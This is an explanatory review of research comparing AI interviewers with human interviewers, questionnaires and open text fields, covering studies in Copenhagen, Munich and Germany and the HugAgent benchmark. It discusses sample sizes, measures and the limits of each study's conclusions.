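On stated views, the best models come within about 7 points of the human retest. On hypothetical changes, scores ranged from 52% to 69% across all systems, and several barely beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. The leeway in scoring inflates that rule's score. When it misses, its average error is 2.54 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.40 for Qwen-plus and 0.68 for the people themselves.

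The models mostly failed by predicting no change when there was one. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A researcher who used it to forecast reactions to a new policy would therefore tend to underestimate how many people react.

Longer transcripts helped a little with stated views, by up to 5 points, though the estimates were uncertain. They made almost no difference to predictions of change. In one experiment with 23 participants, Li and colleagues kept the first seven answers about cameras and replaced the later ones with talk about the weather. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. When they removed the first seven answers instead, accuracy fell sharply.

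Seven questions may not be enough. HugAgent's interviewer turns to narrow questions about causes and effects partway through, so its later questions may bring out less new information than broader ones would. Chopra and Haaland found that people's deeper ideas about how the stock market works tended to come up later in the interview, after their initial reasons.

### Swapping people and topics

A model could do well on HugAgent without learning anything about the individual, for example by guessing what a person of that age and income usually thinks. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the information the model received. These are the results for GPT-4o.

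| Information given to GPT-4o | Stated views | Ratings after a hypothetical change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The same person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

Giving the model another person's interview did not help, so the transcripts do contain information about the individual. This is encouraging for research on contested questions, which needs transcripts that are specific to the person interviewed. However, some of the improvement over demographic details may come from the questionnaire, since the model received survey answers along with the person's own transcript.

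The same person's interview on another topic was almost as useless. An interview showing how someone reasons about healthcare did not help GPT-4o infer their stated views on cameras. Li and colleagues conclude that models match associations within a topic and don't capture a person's consistent way of reasoning.

That may be right, but people may also lack such a consistent way of reasoning. Someone can judge cameras by their own sense of safety and housing by its effect on property prices, so an interview about one contains little about the other. The human retest can't settle this, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier answers on the same topic. A fairer benchmark would be how well human readers make the same predictions from the other topic's transcript. If they also failed, the limitation would be in the transcripts.

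### What people did eight months later

In August and September 2023, Chopra and Haaland used GPT-4 to interview Americans about not investing in the stock market. The first version of their paper covers 395 interviews, and later versions cover 381. The interviews lasted about 30 minutes. Over 95% of respondents answered every question, and they wrote as much per answer at the end as at the beginning. About 82% rated the experience as positive, and 53% said they would prefer an AI interviewer to a human one.

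Most people had several reasons, and some reasons unexpectedly occurred together. Those who felt they lacked the knowledge to invest also tended to say they lacked the money. Many believed that investing means picking good stocks and avoiding bad ones, which takes expertise. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, half of whom owned stocks, owners and non-owners differed systematically in this belief.

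In May 2024, the researchers resurveyed 266 of the original respondents. Three measures involved real incentives: how much people wanted insurance against losing money, how much they would pay for an investment course, and what they believed about the performance of actively managed funds. Codes from the interviews predicted this behaviour, which is evidence against the worry that what people say in interviews has little to do with how they act.

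Later accounts give the gap as either six or eight months. Chopra and Haaland wrote "half a year" in the summary of their study registration and "eight months" in the paper's revised abstract. The dates in the registration support eight months.

Their result is probably the best evidence here that researchers can use a transcript to learn about more than the conversation itself. But the follow-up used selected codes, and the researchers registered the study in December 2024, after collecting the data, so the registration doesn't show that they chose those codes beforehand. Prediction also doesn't prove that people's stated reasons caused their choices. For example, someone with little money might say that investing takes expertise and also want insurance against losses, both because they can't afford to lose anything.

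### Two-hour interviews with 1,000 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour AI interviews with about 1,000 people to simulate each of them.

Li and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for judging a simulation by how consistently people repeat their own answers. They also note that the study mainly tests fixed outcomes and doesn't track how a person's reasoning changes.

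HugAgent's later results suggest that this difference matters. GPT-4o's accuracy divided by the people's own accuracy is 0.88 for stated views but only 0.74 for ratings after a hypothetical change. A model that can reproduce someone's current answers is evidently less able to predict how they would react to something new. The swaps between topics also suggest why a two-hour interview might work well for a general survey, because it can cover so many topics that the person has already talked about something related to many of the survey questions. A short interview about cameras would give a model much less relevant information if the next question were about immigration.

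## Comparison with human interviewers

A fair comparison between AI and human interviewers keeps the topic, interview guide, medium and available time the same, and assigns respondents to interviewers at random. Otherwise, differences in the answers may have causes other than interviewing skill. If an AI interviewer gets longer answers about station cameras from fifty people than a human interviewer gets from fifty others, the AI-led interviews may have lasted longer, or one group may have typed while the other spoke.

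The skill of the human interviewer is harder to hold constant. Human interviewers range from students with ten minutes of instruction to sociologists with thirty years of fieldwork. An AI interviewer could do better than the student and much worse than the sociologist, so a claim that it matches "human interviewers" means little unless the researchers report those interviewers' training and experience.

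### Measures of interview quality

Researchers also have to decide what makes one interview better than another, and qualitative researchers have no agreed standard. Guven and colleagues used three measures, drawing mainly on Small and Calarco's *Qualitative Literacy*, the book behind Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt:

- Exposure is how much time and material the interviewer gets from the respondent. The researchers measured it in minutes, questions answered and characters typed.
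- Specificity is how concrete and detailed an answer is, from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very specific).
- Relevance is how well an answer fits the question, from 1 (completely off-topic) to 5 (completely on-topic).

These measures are all imperfect. "They sacked the guard" is only 21 characters long but could be the most important thing a person says about the cameras, while a long answer may be padding. The coders also rated each answer with its question but without the rest of the conversation, so "same as at the station" would look vague even if the respondent had described the station in detail a minute earlier.

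For contested questions, it would be useful to know how many different reasons an interview brought out, and whether the respondent accepts the transcript as a fair account of their view. Specificity and relevance scores don't measure either.

### The Copenhagen experiment

In an October 2026 paper, Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 45 university students to a typed interview with either an AI interviewer running on OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, or one of two humans. The human interviewers had taken advanced methods courses or had research experience, and had practised with the interview guide, but they were not experts. Everyone used the same chat window. The students sat in the room next to the interviewers' and never saw them, but knew whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

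After the researchers discarded the four AI-led interviews from the faulty first day, 20 AI-led and 21 human-led interviews remained.

| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (average) | 31 | 14 |
| Respondent's text per interview (average) | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Respondent's text per answer (average) | 112 characters | 150 characters |
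| Duration (median) | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Specificity (average) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (average) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Skipped questions (total) | 22 | 0 |

The AI interviewer got 65% more text than the human interviewers in roughly the same time. Most of this advantage seems to come from its faster typing. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds per question, so students spent around nine minutes waiting over 14 questions, compared with about a minute and a half with the AI interviewer. When waiting time is excluded from the average durations (26.7 minutes for the human interviewers and 30.3 for the AI interviewer), students in both groups wrote about 112 characters per minute.

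The AI interviewer kept interviewees waiting less but probably didn't make them more talkative. Shorter waits are an advantage in typed chat, but that advantage would mostly disappear in a spoken interview, where a human can ask the next question almost immediately.

The number of questions also depends heavily on the settings, since many of the AI-led interviews reached the limit of 44. If the researchers had allowed one probe per open question, the limit would have been about 26. The human interviewers used the same guide but ran short of time. They asked an average of 14 questions, and the guide contains 14 scripted questions, including two that only check whether the student has a relevant experience. That left little room for probes unless they skipped scripted questions. The researchers dropped a third section of the guide because the human interviewers rarely reached it.

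The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers. The additional probes produced more material, but respondents' answers were no more specific on average.

### Why "no difference detected" does not mean "equal"

Guven and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in specificity between the AI and human interviewers. With about twenty people per group, a test can easily miss a difference that matters, so they also calculated the range of differences compatible with the data. It runs from 0.71 points worse for the AI interviewer to 0.36 points better, with a best estimate of 0.16 points worse. One point on this scale separates "somewhat specific" from "mostly specific", so a 0.71-point deficit would be a serious weakness.

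The interval for relevance is much narrower, from −0.11 to 0.05, and the two kinds of interviewer were about equal on this measure. But the coders gave almost every answer the top score, which shows that people stayed on topic, and that is easy to do in an interview about their own studies.

Keeping the four human-led interviews from the first day also favours the AI interviewer, because their average specificity was 3.21, compared with 3.88 for the later human-led ones. Without them, the interval runs from −0.94 to 0.21, so the humans could be better by almost a full point. Guven and colleagues report this check, and none of their other conclusions change.

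Two coders scored each of 395 answers, and their agreement on specificity was slightly below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. A larger experiment would help, but halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many students.

### The skipped questions

Five students used the chat window's button for skipping a question, 22 times in total, and all five were talking to the AI interviewer. Such a lopsided result would be unlikely if the type of interviewer made no difference (*p* = 0.021, not corrected for the study's other comparisons).

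Guven and colleagues suggest three explanations for the skipping. Students may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, they may have treated the AI-led interview as a kind of survey, or the many probes may have become repetitive. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could have the AI interviewer ask no more questions than the human interviewers ask. If the skipping stopped, repetition would be the likely cause.

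On a contested topic, a skipped question can be a more accurate record than an answer. Someone without a view on immigration policy, for example, might skip a question from a machine but make up an answer for a person who is waiting.

The Copenhagen interviews can't show whether this happens, because they were about getting help with coursework. Few students have a political position to defend on that subject or expect an interviewer to disapprove of their answers.

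### The Munich classroom study

Wuttke and colleagues asked about politics in their 2024 seminar pilot. Students heard a ten-minute talk on good interviewing and then worked in pairs. Each pair did one interview in which an AI questioned one student while the other watched for problems, and one in which a student questioned the other. Both interviews used the same guide, which asked how ten people should choose between a sushi restaurant and an Italian one when three of them are allergic to fish, what "politics" means, and what is good and bad about Western democracy.

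Two research assistants then reviewed everything the interviewers said and marked each violation of the written guidelines. They found an average of 72 violations per AI-led interview and 64 per human-led interview. The AI-led interviews were longer, at 22 minutes compared with 16, so the AI interviewer committed fewer violations per minute (about 3.3, compared with 4). The two kinds of interviewer tended to break different rules.

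| Rule | Share of violations by the AI interviewer | Share by human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Restate answers now and then to check understanding | 6% | 94% |
| Follow up on surprising or unclear answers | 88% | 12% |
| Don't judge answers | 67% | 33% |
| Don't suggest answers | 25% | 75% |

The totals count every violation equally, which makes little sense for contested questions. Forgetting to restate an answer usually does little harm, and one observer complained that the AI interviewer's summaries took too long. Suggesting an answer is much worse, because the transcript may then contain a reason the respondent never had. By that standard, the human students made the more serious mistakes. But another observer noted that the AI interviewer didn't seem neutral and even added points to the respondent's argument.

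The assistants also rated the answers on five-point scales. Answers to the AI interviewer scored higher for relevance (4.6 against 4.3), while answers to the human interviewers scored higher for specificity (3.6 against 3.1) and engagement (3.2 against 2.6). With only eleven interviews, chance could explain any of these differences. However, the higher specificity with human interviewers is consistent with the Copenhagen result, which makes a modest human advantage slightly more believable.

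Answer lengths are hard to compare because the medium differed between the groups. The human-led interviews were spoken, while most people typed at least some of their answers to the AI interviewer because its speech recognition worked badly. Answers to the AI interviewer were longer on average (52 words against 33), but this may simply reflect how people entered them, since typed answers averaged 21 tokens and dictated ones 63.

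Respondents were equally satisfied with both kinds of interview (3.8 out of 5), but found the AI-led ones less interesting (2.5 against 3.9) and were less willing to repeat them. The faulty speech recognition may partly explain these differences.

### Grades from sociologists

In August 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel used GPT-4o to interview twenty people by typed chat on seven topics, including climate change, trust in government and the US election. Sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics, who knew qualitative interviewing, then graded each interview against what a human expert could have achieved with the same person in the same kind of chat. A grade of 1 meant the interview was as good as one by the worst human expert, 3 as good as one by the average expert, and 5 as good as one by the best.

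Two graders read each transcript and gave forty grades in total, averaging 2.95. There were thirteen each of 2s, 3s and 4s, one 1 and no 5s. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that the AI interviewer was comparable to an average expert working by chat, but never matched the best.

Because the expert in this comparison is imaginary, a grader who sees that the AI interviewer failed to ask about a remark can't know what the respondent would have said if asked. If someone mentioned the night guard only after a patient question about the station, a transcript without that question would contain no hint of a guard. The graders also disagreed a good deal. The correlation between the two grades for the same transcript was 0.41, or 0.62 without one outlier.

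In June and July 2025, Geiecke and Jaravel ran a better test with human interviewers. Four PhD students or recent graduates from the LSE and Oxford interviewed people face to face and by typed chat, while AI interviewers used typed chat and voice. The voice interviewer used a June 2025 audio version of GPT-4o. Eight sociology PhD students graded the transcripts without being told which kind of interview each came from. They gave each transcript two grades, comparing it with what an expert could have achieved in 30 minutes by typed chat and in 30 minutes face to face.

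| Interview | Grade relative to an expert in typed chat | Grade relative to an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, typed chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, typed chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI interviewer's lead over the humans in typed chat (0.4 or 0.5 points) could be due to chance. The difference between the AI voice interviews and the face-to-face ones could also be due to chance, and its direction depends on the standard of comparison.

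The only clear difference is between the two kinds of human-led interview. By the face-to-face standard, the sociologists scored 1.3 points lower when they typed, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The AI interviewer also scored lower in typed chat than by voice, but the gap was smaller. In this test, the medium mattered at least as much as whether the interviewer was human.

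The Copenhagen experiment was fair in that everyone typed, but typing seems to handicap human interviewers much more than AI ones. For a researcher deciding whether to replace face-to-face interviews with typed AI-led ones, the relevant comparison is 3.6 with 2.8, and on these figures the human interviewers are probably better. A researcher choosing between face-to-face interviews and AI voice interviews has much less reason to expect a difference.

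Even this test leaves out part of what a human interviewer does, because the graders read transcripts of the face-to-face interviews rather than listening to the recordings. A warm tone or a well-timed pause could improve the grade only if it changed what the respondent said.

### Was the Copenhagen experiment the first?

Wuttke and colleagues compared AI-led and human-led interviews in their 2024 pilot, and described their analysis as the first detailed one. Guven and colleagues cite that pilot and adopt its specificity scale, but they go too far in saying that nobody before them had directly tested whether AI-led interviews produce data as good as human-led ones.

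They also write that Geiecke and Jaravel's study doesn't compare AI-led interviews with human-led ones. The July 2025 version of the study does, with both human and AI interviewers using typed chat. The Copenhagen group released an early version of its paper that same month. According to Guven and colleagues, Geiecke and Jaravel updated their paper in November 2025 with a comparison involving two large open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick.

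Of these three studies, only the Copenhagen experiment combines random assignment, the same medium for everyone and ratings of individual answers.

*MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) reports two further comparisons using the two-model system that SparkMe was later compared with. In one, ten researchers from different fields each had a human-led and an AI-led interview about using AI in their work, and reviewers analysed the transcripts without knowing which was which. The AI-led interviews produced comparable technical insights, but the human-led ones captured cultural context and emotional nuance better. This is plausible, but ten people is a very small sample, and anyone who answers the same questions twice has had time to think before the second interview. Talking to an AI interviewer about the merits of AI is also an unusual case.

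Liu and Yu's other comparison is much larger but less useful. They compared 121 AI-led interviews with 1,271 human-led ones from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast interviews, and report that the AI-led ones were richer in information. They measured richness by the variety of words, so an answer that rambles across many subjects can score well. They also used statistical matching to make the two sets similar in length and subject, but broadcast interviews still differ from research interviews because a journalist works for an audience and a guest may have come to promote something.

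Large randomised comparisons are possible, at least in business. Poets and Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* describes an experiment led by the economist Brian Jabarian that randomly assigned more than 70,000 job applicants to three groups, including one interviewed by human recruiters and one by an AI voice interviewer. The experiment tested interviewing as a way to choose employees, and applicants have a strong reason to cooperate and present themselves well, so it is weak evidence about how well an AI interviewer can find out why someone opposes immigration.

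### What an expert interviewer might add

None of these studies compared an AI interviewer with highly experienced interviewers on contested topics. Guven and colleagues warn against reading their result as evidence that AI can replace experts, and they recommend using expert interviewers wherever resources permit. Experts can change direction when an unexpected theme comes up, and they know many ways of listening and probing. They can also build the trust that leads people to speak openly.

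When asked whether the cameras make them feel safer, the person at the station might pause, look away and say "I suppose so". An expert interviewer might notice the pause and wait, and the person might then mention the guard. In typed chat, the pause looks like slow typing and the answer like mild agreement. Even a transcript of a spoken interview might contain only the three words.

Trust may matter even more when people fear being judged. Someone who wants less immigration but likes their immigrant colleagues may first want to know whether the interviewer will treat them as a bigot. A skilled person can put them at ease in the first few minutes. The Copenhagen guide left out the usual opening conversation for building rapport, which probably hurt the human interviewers more than the machine. (Some people may find it easier to be frank with a machine, which would work in the other direction.)

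Large projects rarely employ expert interviewers. The American Voices Project, a large US interview study, trained non-expert research assistants to use a specific guide, much like the two interviewers in Copenhagen. For a study of a thousand people, the realistic alternatives to an AI interviewer are newly trained assistants or a questionnaire with open text fields. An AI interviewer that is slightly worse than a good assistant could still be the better choice if the project could otherwise afford only fifty interviews.

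This reply works for studies that need many interviews. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to understand twenty people in depth, and it doesn't show that AI-led interviews are good enough for a particular purpose. If both the assistant and the AI interviewer miss the night guard, running a thousand interviews won't correct the omission. A project could check for such gaps by having an expert interview a random subset of perhaps thirty people and looking for important reasons that the expert keeps finding but the AI interviewer never records.

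### A model that suggests probes to a human

Researchers can also have a human conduct the interview while a language model suggests follow-up questions. The human judges the mood and decides what to ask, and the model's suggestions may draw on a remark that the human overlooked.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 17 interviewers, who each led a 15- to 30-minute interview on a topic they chose. One researcher played the respondent. Another joined as a second interviewer and typed the respondent's answers into GPT-4o, which returned one to three follow-up questions. The second interviewer chose when to read them out, sometimes asking one occasionally, sometimes one at regular intervals, and sometimes several in a row. The participants learned only afterwards that these questions came from a model.

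Most of the 17 interviewers liked the model's questions, and 14 thought they fitted the topic well. One said that a suggestion had captured exactly the point they had missed. Others valued the time to plan their next question while the respondent answered the model's, which one participant described as "catching my breath".

Relevance alone didn't impress every interviewer. One said relevant questions aren't difficult to ask and wanted striking ones. Another was asking about gaps in smart-home technology and already had a next question in mind, but had to improvise when a suggested question turned the conversation to the technology's emotional value. On a contested topic, an interruption like this could end a line of questioning just as the respondent was getting to a reason they found hard to admit.

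A second paper on the same 17 interviewers, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, covers their worries. These fall into five groups:

- Harmful language: the model might produce something offensive that the interviewer can't repair. One participant imagined it telling an immigrant that their accent is unpleasant.
- Disrespect: an interviewer who keeps looking at a screen may seem uninterested. One participant thought it was disrespectful for an AI to question a human at all.
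- Unequal participation: people who are used to such systems may know how to get a good response from them, while others are at a disadvantage.
- Unclear responsibility: it may be uncertain who is at fault when the model suggests something inappropriate. One participant would blame themselves if they had built a model for interviews, but would consider mistakes normal in a general-purpose one.
- Privacy: the model's provider may receive sensitive remarks, and telling respondents about the AI may make them less trusting.

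These concerns are mostly predictions. The respondent was a researcher, and the second interviewer could edit or withhold any question, so nobody was exposed to an offensive question. A few participants thought the model might make fewer mistakes than a person, especially if a human could intervene. Ten of the 17 participants were novices and only two had published more than three qualitative papers, so experienced interviewers may have different concerns.

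Interviewers are responsible for the questions they choose to ask, even if mistakes are normal in a general-purpose model. A respondent who hears an insulting question will hardly care which kind of model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that suggestions stay in the background, where the interviewer can approve, hold or skip each one, and that teams record which ones they used. That record would be particularly useful for contested topics, because a researcher could check whether a phrase such as "being watched" came from the respondent or from a suggested question.

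The study doesn't show whether the suggestions improve interviews. The researchers asked the interviewers for their impressions but had no comparison group working without suggestions. The arrangement also doesn't save labour, since every interview still needs a human, and this version needed two.

Having a person review questions suggested by a model might work better in typed chat, where the human interviewers in Copenhagen took so long to write each question. If the person could approve or adjust a suggested question in ten seconds, the human-led interviews would lose much of their speed disadvantage, and the person could still stop a bad question before the respondent saw it. Testing this would only require adding a third group to the Copenhagen design.

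## Comparison with questionnaires

Most projects that can't afford human interviewers use a questionnaire, so an AI interviewer is worth using only if it can do something a questionnaire can't. Suppose a town has installed cameras and wants to know what its residents think of them.

| What the town wants to know | Better instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do older residents support the cameras more than younger ones? | Questionnaire | Everyone answers the same item on the same scale |
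| Has support fallen since last year? | Questionnaire | The town can repeat the item word for word |
| Why do opponents object? | Interview | Nobody has to think of the reasons in advance |
| Which reason comes to mind first? | Interview | A list of options shows people all the reasons at once |
| Do people connect the cameras with the loss of the night guard? | Interview | People can explain the connection in their own words |

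An open text field can also collect reasons, and it is cheaper and simpler than an interview, so an AI interviewer has to improve on it too.

### The German migration study

In their autumn 2025 study, Wuttke and colleagues gave the same people both a questionnaire and a language-model interview. They recruited members of two commercial online panels and randomly assigned 1,039 of them to a voice interview (317 people), a chat interview (376) or a choice between the two (346). The chat interviewer used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the voice interviewer used OpenAI's August 2025 GPT Realtime model.

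After the interview, respondents filled in a questionnaire containing all the migration items from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a large academic survey of voters. They then compared the two experiences.

The analysis included only 571 people, 55% of the original group. The researchers lost about a quarter of the group because they could not match the interview to the questionnaire. Most of the others they lost, roughly 200 people, gave up or sent fewer than five messages, and these people were concentrated among those who had to use voice. Including people who chose their mode, the researchers kept 57% of the chat group and 52% of the voice group.

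Among those who answered a question about technical problems, 31% of the excluded respondents reported major problems starting the interview, compared with 1% of those the researchers kept. The study's favourable ratings therefore come mostly from people for whom the software worked.

### Voice and chat

| | Voice | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's words per interview (average) | 609 | 300 |
| Respondent's words per interview (median) | 556 | 222 |
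| Duration (median) | 9.6 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| Words in the respondent's fifth message (average) | 40 to 44 | 53 |
| Words in the respondent's tenth message (average) | 42 | 16 |
| Respondents with no problems giving answers | 56% | 79% |

People said about twice as much by voice as they typed in the chat, in roughly the same time. Chat answers started out longer but soon shrank. Wuttke and colleagues say respondents tired at about the tenth turn, but most of the drop in their turn-by-turn averages comes earlier. After the tenth turn, chat answers stayed at around 10 to 15 words. Spoken answers became much shorter only near the end of long interviews.

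The effort of typing is the most likely reason that respondents to the text interviewer slowed down. Broad opening questions invite longer answers than later probes, but the voice interviewer used the same guide, and its respondents did not slow down in the same way. However, the two systems used different models, and only the voice system let people interrupt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking.

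The question about which measures Germany should take is the last of the five main questions in the guide, so many chat respondents were probably already writing very little when they reached it. When a researcher counts reasons, one that people tend to raise late will therefore look rarer in chat than in voice, even if equally many people hold it.

The researchers also conclude, partly from sentence length, that typed answers reflect deeper elaboration. Typed sentences have a mean of 29 words and spoken ones 18, but the medians are 19 and 17. A few people who write long messages without full stops could produce most of the difference in means, so this conclusion seems doubtful.

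Voice is better suited to long interviews, but making it compulsory is risky. Of the 346 people who had a choice, 249 chose chat. Geiecke and Jaravel found more support for voice in January 2025, when 389 Americans talked about inflation with a December 2024 audio version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, 54% said they preferred both sides to speak, and 16% preferred both sides to write. But these people had all just taken part in a voice interview, whereas the German respondents chose beforehand, when some may have been somewhere noisy or without a working microphone.

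### What supporters of each party talked about

To see what the interviews added to the questionnaire, Wuttke and colleagues divided the transcripts into 16,034 short segments and sorted them by topic and type of argument, using a language model. Two researchers checked the model's work. The team then compared supporters of different parties. The scale in the table runs from 1 (make immigration easier) to 11 (restrict it).

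| Party | Average position in the questionnaire | Some results from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 2.5 | 29% began with humanitarian concerns, which made up 12% of segments |
| SPD (centre-left) | 5.2 | Social cohesion made up 19% of segments |
| FDP (market-liberal) | 6.6 | 50% began with the labour market; social cohesion made up 9% of segments |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 7.5 | The labour market was the most common opening topic |
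| AfD (far right) | 10.3 | Border control was the most common opening topic; humanitarian concerns made up 1% of segments |

The topics respondents raised first are probably the best example of what a questionnaire misses. Half of the FDP supporters thought of jobs first, and a questionnaire that already listed jobs, crime and culture could not have shown this.

The researchers also say that SPD and FDP supporters hold similar positions for different reasons. But the two groups' positions differ by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the FDP and the CDU/CSU. Comparing people who gave exactly the same answer on the scale would be more convincing.

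They also conclude that people organise their thinking around failures of government more often than around threats to culture, which researchers have studied much more. But one of the guide's five main questions is how the parties have handled migration. Answering it almost inevitably means talking about government, so the guide may have produced part of this result. It is less likely to have influenced the opening topics, because they come before most of the guide.

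People mostly made assertions, even though an interviewer asked them for reasons. Among supporters of every party, claims and value judgments made up 51% to 58% of the steps in their arguments, while personal anecdotes made up 9% to 11% and statistics less than 2%. Causal explanations ranged from 12% among AfD supporters to 21% among supporters of Die Linke. This fits Converse's view that many people have little reasoning behind their positions, but it could also mean that the interviewer did not probe enough.

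Wuttke and colleagues warn that these party comparisons are exploratory. They had not planned the text analysis in detail before collecting the data, and the panels are not random samples of Germans. The percentages are also shares of segments, so a talkative supporter counts for more than a quiet one.

### Why people liked the interview but preferred a questionnaire

Respondents found the AI interview more motivating and engaging than the questionnaire, and a large majority thought it captured their individual views better. Yet many said they would prefer a questionnaire next time.

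Wuttke and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference for a questionnaire. One is that typing is tiring, and the preference was strongest among people who had used chat. The other is that some people assigned to voice would have chosen chat, and may have held this against the interview. People who chose voice, rather than being assigned to it, strongly preferred the AI interview to the questionnaire.

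The effort explanation is convincing because a fuller record of someone's opinion mainly helps the researcher, while the respondent has to type it. A respondent can therefore sincerely say that the interview represented them better and still want a questionnaire next time.

In Geiecke and Jaravel's August 2024 study of what gives people a sense of meaning in life, only 12% of the people interviewed by GPT-4o would have preferred to answer in open text fields, and 76% would not. Respondents have to type in both formats, so the interview is not more work. Some respondents said a blank text box would have felt like a school essay.

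In the German study, the questionnaire always came second, which could also have affected the comparison. By then, people had just spent ten minutes thinking about migration and could answer quickly. Randomising the order would show how much this matters. Researchers can also assign each person to only one format, as Austin and colleagues did in their experiment on immigration and tariffs.

The stated preference matters for researchers who want to interview the same people every year. If people who find chat tiring drop out, later rounds will increasingly consist of those who enjoy writing about politics.

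### Interviews and open text fields

For the meaning-in-life study, Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 466 Americans and randomly assigned them to an AI-led interview or three open text fields. They asked the text-field group to spend about 15 minutes on the main field. The interviewed group wrote an average of 460 words, 142% more than the text-field group's 190.

Respondents also rated how well the text captured what gives them a sense of meaning, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well). The average was 3.58 for the interviews and 3.45 for the open text fields. This difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is very small given that the interviews produced more than twice as much text. The AI interviewer itself asked for the rating, which may have made some people more generous.

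Two sociology PhD students then each compared twenty interviews with twenty open-text responses, in pairs. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgments, the two equally informative in nine, and the open-text response more informative in one. This result looks much stronger than the respondents' ratings, but the researchers had paired the texts by length rank, matching long interviews with long open-text responses and short with short, so the interview usually still had far more words. The one open-text response judged more informative was the longest in the sample.

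These comparisons show that interviews elicit more from people than open text fields do. They can't show whether the language model caused the difference, because the people with open text fields got no follow-up questions. Perhaps any follow-up would have helped, even one the researchers wrote in advance.

### Model-written and fixed follow-ups

Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* with 399 respondents who worked in the United States for a large technology company. The respondents chatted about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and goals. Each person answered three main questions, with two follow-ups after each.

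One group got two fixed follow-ups, which asked them to elaborate and to give an example. A second group got follow-ups that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote based on their answers. A third group also got model-written follow-ups, plus a warm-up question and a final summary that they could confirm or correct.

| | Fixed follow-ups | Model-written | Model-written, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's words (average) | 258 | 255 | 242 |
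| Duration (average) | 12.1 minutes | 14.1 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Satisfaction (11-point scale) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Preference over a survey (above 5 favours the chatbot) | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

People clearly liked the model-written questions better, but they did not write more in reply. The researchers also coded 39 conversations for richness, using ideas from Small and Calarco that Geiecke and Jaravel put into their prompt. Most answers were clear and relevant, but only 32% of the coded segments explained why the person held a belief, and only 22% contained concrete personal evidence. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

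With 13 coded conversations per group, the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a useful advantage for model-written questions. It does show that satisfaction is a poor guide to richness, because the model-written questions raised satisfaction by a wide margin without visibly improving the answers.

Cuevas and colleagues think the model's wording was partly to blame. The model often asked for specifics in a way that led to general answers, such as by asking how AI systems could better promote human autonomy. The fixed request for an example was also hard to beat, because the coders were looking partly for concrete examples. This request resembles the idiographic probe, one of the four kinds that Jacobsen and colleagues compared.

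GPT-3.5-turbo is very old, and sociologists gave much better assessments of GPT-4o in Geiecke and Jaravel's study. But that study had no group with fixed follow-ups, so it doesn't contradict the GPT-3.5-turbo result. A researcher planning a large study could add such a group at little cost. If "Can you give me an example?" draws out specific details as often as a tailored question does, fixed follow-ups may be preferable because they are simpler and easier to repeat exactly.

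### Probes inside an ordinary survey

A researcher can also keep the questionnaire and have a language model follow up on only a few answers. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested this in a web survey of 1,800 people. According to the paper's appendix, one group got no probes, another got probes asking for confirmation, and a third got probes asking for more detail or a more relevant answer.

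The 2025 version of *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* reports more specific, detailed and informative answers to open questions, though the improvement did not appear on every measure or in every subgroup. Confirmation probes had little effect on dropout or respondents' ratings of the survey. The paper recommends using open-ended probes sparingly.

*Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, from NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago where Barari and colleagues work, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that people in the conversational group gave slightly lower ratings and dropped out more often, and that the quality of answers did not improve among people using phones. The phone finding fits the German results, because typing on a phone is even more work than on a keyboard.

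The lower ratings in the NORC experiment do not necessarily contradict the higher ones in Cuevas and colleagues' study. Cuevas and colleagues compared two kinds of follow-up, and every respondent had to answer the same number. In the NORC experiment, probes added work to the standard survey. Respondents seem to prefer good follow-ups to mechanical ones, but often prefer to have none.

### Do more words mean more information?

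Many of these studies count words because counting is easy and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. But length is as rough a measure here as it was in the Copenhagen experiment.

The evidence so far suggests that extra words add some information, but much less than the word counts imply. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, 142% more words went with a rating about 4% higher. However, 31% of the interviews mentioned work as a major source of meaning, compared with 22% of the open-text responses. Some people evidently left a reason out of a blank field but mentioned it when the conversation continued.

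This makes it hard to compare percentages across methods. If a town uses open text fields one year and AI-led interviews the next, the share of residents who mention privacy may rise even if nobody has changed their mind. The same could happen if it switches from chat to voice.

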